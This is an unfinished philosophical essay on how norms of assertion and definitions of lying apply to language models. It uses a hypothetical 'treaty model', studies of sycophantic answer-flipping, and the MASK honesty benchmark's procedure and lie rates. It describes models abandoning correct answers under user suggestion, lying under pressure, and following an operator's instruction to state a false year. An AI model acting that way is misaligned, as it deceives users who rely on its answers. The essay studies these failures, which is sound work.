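Williamson's norm, the strictest of the three best known, is that you should assert something only if you know it. This explains why Lottie shouldn't tell a friend that her ticket has lost until she has seen the result, however unlikely it was to win, and why "It was 1887, but I don't know that" sounds absurd.

Lackey's norm requires only that the statement be reasonable for the speaker to believe. Stella, the creationist teacher, meets it because she has good reason to believe what she teaches about evolution, even though she doesn't believe it. Under Williamson's norm, she is wrong to teach the lesson properly. The third norm is to assert only what you believe, which makes honesty a matter of sincerity. Stella breaks this norm too, but the woman with the stopped clock may say that it is noon because she believes it.

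The table shows how the norms apply to an unhedged "1887" from the treaty model. The model has nothing like Smith's itinerary to base its belief on, so its share of right answers is used to measure how reasonable the belief is.

| Classification | Assert only what you know | Assert only what is reasonable to believe | Assert only what you believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of safety | Never, under strict safety; to direct English questions, if 90% right is enough | Yes at 95% right, doubtful at 60% | Yes, if the disposition to answer 1887 is stable enough |
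| Contextualism | To the quiz player, but not to the clinician or the auditor | To all three, if they ask directly in English | To all three |
| Interest-relative view | To the quiz player, but not to the lawyer | To both, unless stakes also affect what is reasonable | To both |
| Domain restriction | Within the stated range | Within the range, and outside it where the record is good | Wherever the model has the belief |

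The classifications matter most in the first column, because the other two norms don't mention knowledge. The interest-relative view also needs an adjustment, because its most defensible version was about what the user can know, while Williamson's norm is about what the speaker knows. The natural adjustment is to require speakers to assert only what their listeners can come to know from them.

The norms differ more sharply once a user has suggested 1889. If the remark really changes the model's belief, the belief norm allows the model to answer 1889. Lackey's norm does not, at least on the earlier figures, because the odds still favour 1887 by about 4 to 1. If the user instead quotes a good reference work, 1889 becomes reasonable to believe and Lackey's norm allows it. Williamson's norm forbids it in both cases, because 1889 is wrong and nobody can know a falsehood.

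Strict safety combined with Williamson's norm would stop a model from stating almost any date. The belief norm is too permissive, since it lets a model state any error it holds firmly. Lackey's norm is the most workable minimum, but it would let the model tell the lawyer "1887" without any warning. We therefore need to ask what else the model should disclose.

### Whether models assert anything

The norms apply to a language model only if it makes assertions. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models do not. In the best cases of assertion, the speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the listener's goal properly into account and act on it. Anyone who is shown this kind of respect in a joint activity ought to return it, and is "mooching" if they don't. But we owe language models no such respect, so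 they must not have it for us, and Almotahari concludes that they can't assert.

Many philosophers disagree. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn from it in the same way. One could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion". Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion requires cooperation, models can't do it either. If it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, and a model might be more like a reliable clock than a speaker.

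The argument's weak point is its premise that we owe models no respect. Anyone who thinks a model really takes our goals into account will reject that premise, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them. Almotahari also grants that whether to use the word "assertion" is partly a question of terminology. For the user, the dispute affects who is answerable for an answer more than what a good answer contains. The railway, for example, is answerable for a station clock that runs slow.

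### Two things a hedge can report

"I'm not certain" may mean that the model's confidence is low now, as it should be when someone asks about the treaty in the other language and the model is right only 60% of the time. It may also mean that the model's confidence is high but would drop if the prompt changed. This is the case for direct English questions, where accuracy falls from 95% to 30% if the user includes a wrong year.

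Calibration, the usual measure of honest confidence, covers only the first meaning. A model is calibrated if 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. It can be calibrated on direct questions and still abandon its answers as soon as someone objects, as the model in Xu and colleagues' pilot often did.

Fragility of this kind doesn't make an answer to a neutral question any less likely to be right. It matters for how the user should read the rest of the conversation. Suppose, as before, that users who volunteer a year are right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the model agrees with 99% of the right suggestions and 70% of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the probability that the user's year is right is

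0.7 × 0.99 / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.77

The model's agreement raises the probability that the user's year is correct by only seven percentage points, whereas its disagreement lowers that probability to about 7%. A user who knew this would give little weight to "You're right, it was 1889" but pay close attention to "No, it was 1887". Adding "probably" would not give the user this information, and it would make the model's answer to a direct English question sound less reliable than it is.

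### How to word a disclosure

A graded disclosure could read, "It was 1887. I'm about 95% sure." This is short, and users can compare the figure with their own reliance threshold. But it reports only present confidence, and a longer text would contain many such figures. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a score between 0 and 1 after every sentence. A page of diplomatic history in that format might contain 30 scores, and in the experiment with medical questions described earlier, people checked less when each step had a score. The prompt also states that the model has perfect access to its own confidence, but stating this doesn't give the model that access.

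A stakes-based disclosure could read: "It was 1887. That should do for a quiz, but look it up before you cite it in court." This has little downside if the user has mentioned a court. Otherwise, the model has to guess the purpose or attach the warning to every date, and a warning on every date doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Declining to answer is worse. If the model withheld the year because it fell short of the lawyer's threshold of 0.99, the quiz player would lose an answer with an expected value of 0.90, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1.

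For a domain-restricted disclosure, the model might write, "It was 1887. I'm reliable on this when you ask directly in English, but if you suggest another year I may wrongly agree." This is the only one of the three disclosures that mentions how easily the answer can be flipped. It is also the longest, and most of it concerns situations that may never arise, so a quiz player would soon find it tiresome. The model should save it for when the user proposes a year or switches language.

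The model can also avoid hedging by giving a less specific answer. In the earlier example, "the 1880s" would have been right on 96 of the 100 prompts. That answer is enough for someone who only needs the treaty's rough period, but it doesn't help the lawyer.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have begun to publish rules on these matters. In the October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them not to mislead anyone by default. They should not make intentionally untrue statements, including white lies, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. They should also be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might be surprised. A developer or user can override these defaults with explicit instructions, but a model may not infer such permission.

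On objective questions, the factual content of a reply "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". If users add their own view, the model may acknowledge it but should not change its stance "solely to agree". The word "solely" allows persuasion, so a model that switched to 1889 because of a reference work would not break the rule.

The treaty model plainly breaks the rule on phrasing, but it can't fix this by choosing different words. Its developer would have to make it less fragile. The rule on withholding information covers deliberate omission, so a model that can't tell that an answer is fragile doesn't break it. The demand to be forthright about surprises fits best, because most people would be surprised that a system that gives the year confidently in English often gets it wrong in another language.

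OpenAI has since updated the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the update of August 18, 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification is relevant to the treaty model's worst condition, because a user who begins "As the treaty dates from 1889" has supplied a false premise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely the models follow it.

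Independent tests suggest that the models of early 2026 were some way from this target. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models write arguments for the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question and, if it was right, read one of those arguments and answered again. Nobody expressed disagreement or applied social pressure. The most stable model, a Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, gave up 17.5% of its right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and a small Llama model gave up 97.3%.

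The arguments were reasons of a sort, so some of these flips count as persuasion. But each model had written the arguments on request and should have been able to recognize their flaws. Telling the model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session raised the average flip rate from 48.7% to 55.7%, and GPT-5.1's from 23.4% to 30.4%. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, so models that use it may well do better. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT by March 2026.

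### Whether a model can predict its own flips

A model needs some idea of which changes would flip its answer before it can warn users that the answer is fragile. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models can predict such flips. They sampled a model's answers to an original prompt and to an altered one, and recorded a flip if the most common answer changed. Separately, they showed the model both prompts and asked whether the alteration would change its answer.

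One example from Zeng and colleagues is a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 623. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both got it right. After Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini in all ten. Yet when asked to predict the statement's effect, both models said it would make no difference. This may be partly because a model that sees the two versions side by side can easily spot the misleading addition, which it failed to do when it saw only the altered problem.

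Raw accuracy is a poor measure of this ability. If an alteration flips 5% of a model's answers, a model that always predicts "no flip" is right 95% of the time but gives no warning of the flips that occur. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only the model's overall flip rate, from the model's score. A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the dummy. Across 18 models, skill was measurable but far from perfect, and some smaller models predicted flips better than several of the strongest ones.

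Predictions about other habits also went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would call at least one function from a list of common ones. Only one of five samples did. Five samples are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they make 92% very hard to believe. The model's reasoning had mentioned the alternative used in the other four samples, but dismissed it as rare.

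Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions made models from three open families better overall at predicting their own behaviour, including on some kinds of question they had not trained on. It is less clear that the trained models rely on introspection. If they did, each should predict itself better than another model can. A trained Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, but another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction.

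*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports similar evidence from images. After training on its own results, a model could partly predict which image conditions would lower its accuracy in particular, but a different model that had learned to read the same answers did about as well. It is still unclear whether models' reports about themselves contain anything that an outsider couldn't work out from their replies.

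Models have trouble putting even their current confidence into words. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which leading models mostly failed to express their own uncertainty faithfully, with or without special prompts. The treaty model might therefore be only roughly right when it says "I'm about 95% sure," and it might barely be able to give the domain-restricted warning.

### Where the model cannot tell

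A duty to warn means little for a model that can't predict which of its answers will flip. Its developer can identify those answers by testing, then publish the results or have a program attach them to the answers, much as a drug manufacturer lists side effects in a leaflet. If other systems predict a model's flips about as well as the model does, their warnings will be about as accurate as its own. Placing the duty on the developer also avoids the dispute over whether models assert anything, because a company can owe its customers a warning either way.

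Developers can test kinds of question, even though they can't test every fact. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' study, flip rates ranged from 20.9% in one subject area to 80.8% in another, so a warning by subject would be useful, though it would be a poor guide to any single fact. A general notice that the model makes mistakes doesn't meet the duty to warn, because it applies equally to the answers that need checking and to those that don't.

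The developer also cannot foresee every use, but a company that builds the model into a service for speakers of the other language knows who its users are, and it should test the 60% condition before the service opens. Having the model warn users when its answers are fragile is riskier for both companies. Zeng and colleagues caution that an unreliable self-report can be worse than none. Users who have learned to expect a warning will take its absence as a reason not to check.

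The model should still say when it has changed an answer and why, since this doesn't require it to predict its own behavior. For example, it could say, "I said 1887 earlier. I'm switching to 1889 because of the reference work you quoted." If the user has offered only an opinion, the model has no such reason to switch and should keep to 1887, perhaps with less confidence. The reason it gives may not be the real cause of the switch, but the user still learns that the model has given two answers and that at least one is wrong.

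## Whether lying requires a stable belief

A model that gives a fragile answer without a warning may mislead its users, but it doesn't lie to them if it believes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false and intends the other person to believe it is true.

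Philosophers disagree about whether liars must intend to deceive. A student caught cheating may deny it to a headmaster who obviously knows better, and many philosophers call that a bald-faced lie. The belief condition, that liars assert something they disbelieve, is less controversial, and Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* describes it as widely accepted. On the traditional view, the statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but on this view the prisoner has still lied.

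Philosophers dispute whether models can assert anything or intend to deceive anyone. Fragile answers raise a separate problem about the belief condition. If the treaty model says 1889, it lies only if it believes that year is wrong, and that belief may be weak or may depend on the question's wording.

### A speaker who is 60% sure

Marsili's *Lying* describes a cook whose dinner guest asks whether the curry contains nutmeg, because she has a mild intolerance. He made it the day before with a lot of random spices, and he is fairly confident, but not sure, that he put nutmeg in. Since he can't be bothered to prepare anything else, he tells her there is none. Suppose his credence that the curry contains nutmeg, and so that his statement is false, is 0.6.

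Philosophers largely agree that the cook is lying, but his statement may not meet the traditional definition of a lie. *Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss 2017) treats a credence of 0.6 as too low for belief. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* compares two alternative definitions that Thomas Carson proposed. The strict one requires the speaker to think the statement is at least probably false. If "probably" means a credence of about 0.75, the cook again doesn't count as lying. The weak one requires only that the speaker doesn't believe the statement is true. The cook meets this definition, but so do people who have no idea whether what they say is true.

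Marsili's own condition, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, falls between the two. It requires the speaker to be "more confident in the falsity of p than in its truth", where p is the statement. The cook's credence is 0.6 that his statement about the nutmeg is false and 0.4 that it is true, so he is lying by this condition. His lie is less insincere than it would be if he were certain that the statement was false.

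Krauss starts instead from what is wrong with lying, which he thinks is the risk that it imposes on the listener. If only full disbelief made a lie, he argues, the concept would be as arbitrary as a definition of theft that ignored anything worth less than $100. On his worse-off requirement, a speaker lies only if the speaker expects the listener, on trusting the statement, to end up with a less accurate credence. Krauss leaves the measure of accuracy open. A common one is the squared distance from the truth. If the speaker's credence in the statement is *s* and the listener's is *x*, the inaccuracy that the speaker expects is

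s × (1 − x)² + (1 − s) × x²

The cook's credence in his statement is 0.4. If the guest is undecided, at 0.5, and his answer moves her to 0.8, her expected inaccuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The expected damage is 0.15, so the cook meets the requirement. But suppose the guest thinks she can smell nutmeg, and the cook's answer only moves her from 0.1 to 0.4. Her expected inaccuracy falls from 0.33 to 0.24, so Krauss must say that the cook isn't lying. Krauss accepts this result for a case with the same figures, in which the speaker wants to correct a listener's overconfidence, but it is harder to accept for a cook who just wants to avoid making another meal.

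Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, objects that on Krauss's account, whether a speaker is lying depends too much on what the listener already thinks. If the guest is certain that there is no nutmeg, the cook's denial can't make her any less accurate, so he isn't lying. If she is only 90% sure and the denial raises her credence slightly, he may be lying, even though he says the same thing with the same credence in both cases. Benton's other objection concerns honest speakers. Suppose two people are each 80% sure of something true, and one asserts it, which moves the other to 90%. The speaker should expect this to make the listener slightly less accurate, because the listener is now more confident than the speaker thinks reasonable. Krauss need not call this a lie, since he offers only a necessary condition for lying, but his explanation of why lying is wrong implies that a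 speaker who is trying to tell the truth also does something wrong.

Krauss in turn objects to Marsili's condition with the example of a speaker who is 51% sure of a statement and expects that saying it will make an undecided listener 80% sure. The expected damage is about 0.08, yet the speaker meets the condition for sincerity. Marsili replies that intuitions about such borderline cases are unclear, and that a definition should first match what people call lies. He suggests that a liar may be blamed both for insincerity and for trying to deceive, and that Krauss's measure suits the second. This distinction fits the cook, whose insincerity is mild but who may still do the guest some harm.

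*Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026) treats lying as a matter of degree. It defines the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. Suppose a plain statement has a strength of 0.9, "I swear" raises it to 1 and "I think" lowers it to 0.6. The cook's plain denial is then a lie of degree 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If he swears to it, the degree is 0.6, and if he says he doesn't think he used any, it is 0.2.

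Jung's account captures something the others leave out, since a hedge does make a false statement less dishonest. But a cook who is 80% sure that there is no nutmeg and says so plainly gets a score of 0.1, so he counts as lying a little, although he says what he thinks. Marsili would call such a statement inaccurate, or perhaps misleading. In his view insincerity comes in degrees, but one statement can't be more of a lie than another. Jung would need a threshold to avoid this result, and would then have to decide where to put it.

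Jung's objection to Krauss is less successful. He argues that bald-faced lies leave nobody worse off, so Krauss can't count them as lies. But Krauss's requirement concerns what would happen if the listener trusted the speaker. The headmaster doesn't trust the student, but he would be worse off if he did.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on the cook |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | He believes the statement is false | No lie, if 0.6 is too low for belief |
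| Carson's strict condition | He thinks it at least probably false | No lie, if "probably" means 0.75 |
| Carson's weak condition | He doesn't believe it is true | Lie |
| Marsili | He is more confident that it is false than that it is true | Lie |
| Krauss | He expects it to make the guest less accurate if she trusts him | Possibly a lie if she is undecided, no lie if she is nearly sure there is nutmeg |
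| Jung | Its strength exceeds that of his belief | Lie of degree 0.5 |

### Saying what one knows to be false

Some philosophers think that liars must know, not just believe, that their statement is false. In *Extensions and Connections*, Turri bases this on Williamson's norm of assertion, the rule that you should assert only what you know. Turri argues that lying is cheating at assertion and that cheating is knowingly breaking a rule, so someone who asserts what they know to be false is cheating.

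On this account, the prisoner in Sartre's story tried to lie and failed. Turri cites a survey about Jacob, who tells federal agents that his friend Mary is at the grocery store. He thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is in fact at the store. When people could answer only yes or no, a strong majority said that Jacob lied. When they could also say that he tried to lie but failed, nearly all chose that answer. Marsili reports that later researchers traced the result to flawed questions, and that Turri and his co-author then claimed only that typical lies are false. Even if lies must be false, we can add this requirement to the belief account.

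Benton gives a stronger argument in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*. A careful author believes every claim in her long book but also believes at least one of them is probably wrong. If she asserts them all as one long statement, she asserts something she believes to be false, yet she doesn't seem to be lying. She doesn't know that the statement is false, so the knowledge account also implies that she isn't lying.

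The same problem affects Marsili's condition. A model that is 99% sure of each of 100 unrelated dates should still think that the list probably contains an error. If it says "All these dates are correct", it is more confident that this is false than that it is true. One can reply that reciting a list normally asserts each date separately, and the model is confident of each. This reply works for ordinary lists, but not when a speaker asserts that the whole list is correct.

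Marsili gives two arguments against the knowledge account. The first is that it doesn't follow from Williamson's norm. People who assert something on a hunch may know that they don't know it, and so break the norm knowingly, but they aren't lying if they believe the hunch.

Second, the account misclassifies many ordinary lies. Pinocchio owes a friend 15 liras and has 20 in a hidden pocket, but he says he hasn't got 15 on him. His twin tells the same lie to another friend, but the twin's pocket has a hole he doesn't know about, and the money could easily have fallen out. Even if every coin is still there, the twin's belief that he has the money is unsafe. If knowledge requires safety, he therefore doesn't know that his statement is false, though surely he lied just as Pinocchio did.

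Defenders of the knowledge account can say, along lines Ben Holguín has suggested, that the twins deserve similar blame because they are internally alike and both think they are lying. Marsili answers with a case in which the speakers have different evidence. At a séance, Pinocchio learns that his late grandfather left everything to a woman and becomes convinced that she is his aunt. Out of spite, he tells his aunt that the money went to charity. His counterpart tells her the same thing after hearing from a notary that she is the heir. Only the counterpart knows that he is saying something false, but Pinocchio's foolish reason for his belief doesn't make him any more honest.

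Benton's chapter suggests a way for the knowledge account to soften such verdicts. Pinocchio makes what Benton calls a vicious assertion, because he asserts something he believes he doesn't know. (If he considers the séance good evidence, he may even think he knows the opposite.) This explains why he deserves blame, but not why it seems so natural to call him a liar. Marsili's examples are strong evidence against the knowledge account.

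### If fragile knowledge ruled out lying

The knowledge account would have even odder results for fragile answers. Suppose an exhibition has printed 1889 on its posters by mistake, and its operator instructs the treaty model to give that year. A visitor asks directly in English, and the model answers 1889. Suppose also that the instruction leaves the model's credence in 1887 at 0.95, and that nearly all its remaining credence is in 1889.

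If knowledge requires strict safety, the model doesn't know that 1889 is wrong, because another wording could easily have led it to believe 1889. It therefore isn't lying when it follows an instruction to say 1889. A more stable model that kept to 1887 under every perturbation would be lying if it followed the same instruction. An operator who wanted to avoid the charge of lying would have a reason to choose the less reliable model, which can't be right.

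The model could still lie about other years. To lie by saying 1602, it would only need to know that the treaty does not date from 1602. It never gives that year, so this belief is safe, even though its belief that the treaty dates from 1887 isn't. Fragile knowledge therefore rules out only lies that the model could easily have believed, and these are often the ones most likely to deceive people.

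Attributing knowledge to the model only within a domain gives a better verdict. If the model knows the year when asked directly in English, its answer to the visitor is a lie. But someone has to decide which questions the domain includes, and the operator would have an interest in excluding the visitor's.

If knowledge is interest-relative, then on the knowledge account of lying, whether a statement is a lie can depend on the stakes. Before her game, Anisa knows that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, so she lies if she tells a friend that it didn't. During the game, according to Weatherson, she no longer knows the date. If she then says the same thing to a rival player, the knowledge account implies that she isn't lying, although she has the same evidence and the same wish to deceive.

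For a model, the result depends on whose stakes count. If only the model's own stakes count, stakes make no difference. If the user's stakes count and the model is the knower, "1889" can be a lie to the quiz player, whose threshold is 0.50, but not to the lawyer, whose threshold is 0.99. The lawyer, who has more to lose from the false date, would then have less reason to complain of a lie. Treating the user as the knower avoids this, but only because it leaves open what the model knows, so we could no longer use the knowledge account to determine whether the model lied.

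If the meaning of "knows" shifts with context, so does the meaning of "lied". The quiz player could truly say that the model lied, and the auditor could truly say that it didn't, since it never knew the year. By Lewis's Rule of Attention, a company accused of running a lying model could change what the accusation means by pointing out how often the model fails in another language. A contextualist can answer that a court or regulator should settle the standard beforehand. That would help, but it would still be strange if the visitor had to learn how the model performs in other languages before accusing it of lying in English.

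An account based on credence avoids most of these results because it doesn't depend on close cases. It may not avoid all of them if belief also depends on stakes, which Buckwalter and Schaffer's experiment suggests people assume.

### Weak belief and unstable belief

A belief is weak if the speaker's credence is low when she speaks, and unstable if a small change could easily alter it, however high her credence is now. A witness may be certain today that she saw a red car, even though a lawyer could talk her out of it tomorrow. If she says today that the car was blue, she is lying. Marsili, Krauss and Jung all use the speaker's credence at the time of speaking, so her suggestibility is not an excuse on any of their accounts.

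Some theories of belief require stability. On the stability theory, which Staffel (2016) examines and criticises, a rational person believes something, roughly, if their credence is high and would remain high as they learned more. If lying requires outright belief in this sense, a speaker with a high but unstable credence might not count as a liar. But the theory concerns stability under new information, and changing one neutral wording to another provides no new information.

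A model that drops its answer only when a user objects can still count as believing it, because a belief only has to be stable when nothing pushes the model to say otherwise. A model that gives different years in reply to neutral questions comes closer to having no belief, and the honesty benchmark MASK treats inconsistent answers that way. The treaty model's answers are stable enough to count as a belief in English but not in the other language.

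Models can resemble people whose beliefs conflict. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think* discusses Chan and Kahane's case of a British professor. Her hiring decisions show that deep down she thinks British degrees are the best, but she has looked at the evidence and judges that foreign ones are just as good. To protect university funding, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, even though part of her believes what she says. This suggests that whether she is lying depends on her judgement while she speaks.

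Even that judgement may play no part in what someone says. Pepp describes an anxious host who knows that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian. Seeing that nobody is passing Isaac the steak, the host says, "Isaac might like some meat." He may be reminding himself at that moment that Isaac doesn't eat meat, but he is flustered rather than dishonest. Pepp concludes that the conflict between thought and speech must be in the thinking that motivates and sustains the statement, so merely having a contrary belief in mind is not enough.

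For the treaty model, this means that the access table's row for direct English questions doesn't show whether the model lies under another condition. Its credence in the date 1887 may be 0.95 in that row and much lower while it answers a user who has suggested 1889. Only the credence it has while producing a statement can make that statement a lie.

### Three models that say 1889

Three versions of the treaty example illustrate the consequences. In each, the model says "1889", considers only 1887 and 1889, and has credences that match its rates of correct answers.

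The unsure model receives the visitor's question in the other language, along with the operator's instruction to say 1889. Its credence that 1889 is wrong is 0.6, the same as the cook's.

The changeable model receives the instruction along with a direct question in English. Its credence that 1889 is wrong is 0.95, but it would probably have come to believe that 1889 was right if the visitor had mentioned that year.

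The persuaded model has no instruction. A user writes, "I'm sure it was 1889. Please confirm it for my speech." The message gives the model a reason to please the user and also lowers its confidence that 1889 is wrong to 30%.

In the table's first two cases, the listener is an undecided visitor whose confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In the third, the listener is a user whose confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A plain statement again has a strength of 0.9.

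| Account | Unsure model | Changeable model | Persuaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No lie, if 0.6 is too low for belief | Lie | No lie |
| Marsili | Lie | Lie | No lie |
| Krauss's requirement | Met, with damage of 0.15 | Met, with damage of 0.36 | Met, with damage of 0.03 |
| Jung | Degree 0.5 | Degree 0.85 | Degree 0.2 |
| Knowledge, with strict safety | No lie | No lie | No lie |
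| Knowledge, for direct English questions | No lie | Lie | No lie |

The accounts disagree about the unsure model for the same reasons they disagree about the cook. Marsili's verdict is the most natural, because the model states as fact an answer it rates as more likely wrong than right. Hedging the answer would remove most of the insincerity.

The changeable model is the clearest case of lying without a stable belief. Like the witness who is certain today, it has a belief when it answers, and whether a different question would have changed that belief is irrelevant to whether it lies to this visitor. Only the knowledge account combined with strict safety implies that the model isn't lying, which is a further reason to reject that combination.

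The persuaded model is not lying on any plausible account, because its answer matches what it now believes. This holds whether the message persuaded the model or merely disturbed it, since a belief can be sincerely held without a good reason. Krauss's requirement for lying is met, but only because the user becomes more confident than the model, as in Benton's example of the honest speaker.

Benton describes a similar case from ordinary life. A man is holding his wife's mobile phone, which she has left at home and which looks just like his own. Out of habit, he starts to call her number on it. For a moment he believes that she has her phone with her, although he knows that she doesn't. If he tells someone at that moment that she has it with her, he isn't lying, despite his earlier knowledge. Likewise, the credence of 0.95 that the treaty model would have had without the user's message doesn't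 make its answer a lie.

By this standard, a model whose beliefs always moved at once to wherever its users wanted them would never lie, however many falsehoods it told. It would still have a fault, but a different one. Its developer needs to make its beliefs more resistant, whereas the developer of the changeable model needs to make that model refuse the operator's instruction, and calling both models liars would hide this difference.

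Whether the model lied also depends on how far its belief moved. If the user's message had only lowered the model's credence that 1889 is wrong from 0.95 to 0.6, and the model had answered 1889 anyway, it would have been lying by Marsili's condition. The conversation would read the same in either case. The private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues suggests that models often do adopt the user's view and aren't just being polite, but it doesn't show which of these explains any one answer.

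### Lying and not caring

Some false statements are neither lies nor sincere mistakes, because the speaker doesn't care whether they are true. Harry Frankfurt called such statements bullshit. Kotzee explains that Frankfurt considers bullshit a kind of dishonest assertion, like lying, but even more dishonest.

Carson's weak condition doesn't separate the two, since people who have no opinion also don't believe what they say. Marsili's condition does, because someone with no opinion is not more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Holguín instead holds that people bullshit when they know that they don't know whether something is true, so the cook is bullshitting and not lying. That seems wrong, because the cook cares a good deal whether there is nutmeg in the curry. If he were sure there was none, he could say so honestly.

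When a model has no information about a treaty and states a year anyway, its answer is closer to bullshit than to a lie. Training that rewards guesses, which Kalai and colleagues blame for many confident falsehoods, would encourage such answers. Benton would call such an answer a negligent assertion if the speaker never considers whether they know. That description doesn't fit the treaty model's answer to the visitor, because the model has a fairly firm view of the date.

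The two faults can also occur together. Suppose a tester changes the operator's instruction, and the model repeats whatever year the instruction contains, right or wrong. The model is then indifferent, because the truth has no influence on what it says. But when the instruction contains 1889, the model states something it believes to be false, so it also meets Marsili's condition for lying. Suppose instead that the operator told the model only to keep the real date from visitors, and the model chose to say 1902. Indifference could not explain that answer, because the model would have to use its belief in 1887 to avoid that date reliably.

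## How tests for lying treat unstable beliefs

A tester can't observe what a model believes while it is answering. Tests for lying therefore ask the question again without any pressure to lie, and treat this neutral answer as the model's belief. If a model's neutral answers to the same question disagree, the tester needs a rule for handling them, and that rule can change the model's score a lot.

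### The MASK procedure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, introduced a test with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a proposition whose truth or falsity the testers know, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has five steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. It may have to write a press statement, for instance, or stand by a falsehood it told earlier.
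2. In separate conversations, with no instruction except to be a helpful assistant, the model answers three neutral questions about the same proposition.
3. If the proposition calls for a yes or a no, the model also answers two indirect questions about related details.
4. Another language model reads the replies and works out which answer each one commits to, if any. "Some people say" does not count as a commitment.
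5. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, it has "no belief" and can't have lied. If it has a belief and contradicts it under pressure, it has lied. If it avoids the question under pressure, the program records an evasion.

In one group of examples, the prompt supplies the facts, so there is no question about what the model believes. The test counts only false statements as lies, not withholding the truth. It does not check whether the model intends to deceive anyone, because the situations are supposed to make that intention plausible.

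Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in words meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of examples, including those on which the model had no belief. The table shows some results from March 2025, when these models were current or fairly recent. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

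| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

The small Llama model in the last row had the lowest lie rate of the models tested. But on nearly three quarters of the examples, it either had no consistent belief or avoided the question. When it had a consistent belief and gave a clear answer, it lied about half the time, compared with about a third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

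### What the rule does to the score

Evasions complicate these figures, so an invented case shows the rule's effect more clearly. Two models each answer 100 questions. One has stable beliefs on 90 of them and lies on 36. The other has stable beliefs on 50 and lies on 20. Their lie rates over all questions are 36% and 20%, but both lie on 40% of the questions where they have stable beliefs (36/90 and 20/50). The second model's overall rate is lower only because it has fewer stable beliefs to contradict.

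The lie rate predicts how often a model will lie in situations like those in the test. The share of stable beliefs that the model lies about measures its willingness to lie. A developer who wants to know whether training has made a model more honest needs this second figure, because the lie rate would also fall if training only made the model's answers less consistent.

The difference matters when a company sets a limit. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI adopted a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK in 2025, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Suppose a model lies on 60% of the questions where it has a stable belief. It scores 54% and exceeds the limit if it has stable beliefs on 90 questions in 100, but scores 48% and passes if it has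 them on only 80.

Ren and colleagues were aware of the problem. They found that models trained with more computing power scored lower on honesty, with a correlation of about −0.6. But larger models also give consistent neutral answers more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. When they left out the examples without a belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative, so part of the apparent effect of size came from the rule.

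They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying on a prompt if it lied at least once. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate from 26.6% to 42.1% and GPT-4o's from 44.5% to 63.0%. After they again removed the examples without a belief, model size made no difference by this measure. The increases show that honesty under pressure can be as fragile as a correct answer, since a model that tells the truth on one run may lie on the next.

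### Why inconsistent answers should not count

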